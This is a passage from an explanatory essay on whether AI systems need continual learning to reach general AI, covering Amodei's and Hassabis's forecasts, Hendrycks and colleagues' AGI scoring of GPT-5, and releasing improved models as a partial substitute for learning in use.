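The main reply, associated with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is that broad training plus a long context window may be enough without continual learning. Training on a wide range of tasks could give a model most of the skills a job requires. The context window could supply the details specific to that job, such as who approves invoices and what the client disliked last time. A new employee needs months to learn them partly because people read slowly, whereas a model can read the office's past correspondence before it starts.

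The Remote Labor Index supports the part of this reply about broad training. Teaching skills beforehand may be an inelegant way to produce a good worker, but it raised the automation rate very quickly. It also becomes less wasteful as more people use the same model, because a company can run a million copies of a model it has trained, while a firm that teaches an employee to use Excel gets only one trained employee.

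The evidence for the part about context is much weaker. In the tests that gave agents a series of related tasks, even the best systems achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement, although newer models keep better notes. Patel's argument is about how much a worker improves between the first month and the sixth, which the fast-rising scores in mathematics and freelance work don't measure.

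Amodei's forecast is also still open. According to Kanchwala, he predicted in January 2025 that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years, so the deadline falls between January 2027 and January 2028. The best score on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026 was well short of that level, but it had risen fast enough that his prediction doesn't look absurd.

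### How much memory contributes to an AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57 out of 100, including zero out of 10 for memory storage. A perfect score for memory storage, with no other change, would have raised the total to 67.

The other 33 points were for abilities that continual learning wouldn't automatically supply. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but only four out of 10 for visual processing and three out of 10 for speed. Its weakness in vision fits the trouble agents have had with 3D models and graphical programs.

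These scores describe a model from 2025. Newer models would probably do better at vision and reasoning, but better notes might not raise their memory score. Since Hendrycks and colleagues count document search as a workaround, a model that looks up a colleague's name in a file could still get little or no credit for remembering it. By their definition, a model could score excellently in every other area and still get zero for memory storage.

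### Hassabis's changing forecast

Hassabis has also come to expect general AI sooner. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that it was five to ten years away. In June, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell introduced, he put it at about 2030, give or take a year. By October his estimate was two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Kanchwala, who notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

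24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes Hassabis's confidence partly to progress in agents that can use tools and carry out a series of actions by themselves. It also says he uses a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public will take general AI seriously, which is a reason to be a little cautious about treating his numbers as pure predictions.

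There is no good evidence that Hassabis has stopped thinking general AI needs continual learning, although a shorter forecast could mean that he has. He still listed it as an unsolved problem in April. In October, 24matins put it first among the remaining obstacles, but took the list from the April interview. Kanchwala's account of the October interview doesn't mention continual learning.

His definition of general AI hasn't become easier to meet either. It still requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he considers learning central to them. Most likely, he expects researchers to solve the problem within a few years, or to find that smaller improvements to existing techniques are enough. His forecast is therefore weak evidence against the first premise, though it suggests that one of the people who know the problem best doesn't expect it to hold AI back for long.

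### Replacing the model

Even if models don't learn after their release, users can switch to better ones. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* describes continual learning as the ability to learn in every new moment, as people do, rather than only every few months, when a new training run takes place. For many purposes, learning every few months may be good enough.

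A developer collects recent text, examples of where the current model fails and practice tasks for skills it lacks. The developer uses these to train a new model, then tests and releases it. Between the middle of 2026 and November, Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and the automation rate for its best model rose from 15.8% to 41.3%. Neither model improved while in use, but a customer who switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 got a model that was much better at freelance work. Fable 5.2 was also cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1, the version between them.

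The main cost is delay. Suppose a developer collects new training data every T months and takes a further L months to train, test and release each model. A lesson that could arise at any time then reaches users after an average of

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{T}{2} + L$$

If T is three months and L is two, the average wait is three and a half months. An accountant could wait that long for an assistant to learn most of a new tax law, especially if the assistant can look up the law in the meantime. That wait is too long for an assistant that needs to know about a decision from this morning's meeting.

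Replacing the model also works only for lessons that the developer can see and that many users share. For example, many programmers benefit if the next model makes fewer mistakes in a popular language. Personal details such as Ana's allergy have to stay in private notes, which the user can give to the new model.

Shared models and private notes divide the work somewhat as the brain does. Notes record particular events immediately, and the weights gradually improve through training on material from many sources. Unlike the neocortex, the weights never learn most of what is in any one person's notes. An assistant that has worked at the same firm for three years may have a far better model than when it started, but all its knowledge of the firm is still in its notes.

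A new model can also disrupt existing work by interpreting an old note differently or dropping a behavior that a customer depended on, so a careful firm would have to test it before switching. People also change as they learn, but their way of working doesn't usually change so much at once.

Whether replacing models with better ones counts as continual learning depends on whether the system is a single model or the company that makes it. No single model qualifies, but a company that keeps releasing better models does seem to learn from experience. Park would object that the company's engineers do much of the learning, because they decide which failures matter and how to train on them. This objection would be much weaker if AI could do that work too. In Epoch's test, though, the better of the two models achieved only 15% of the improvement that people had found.
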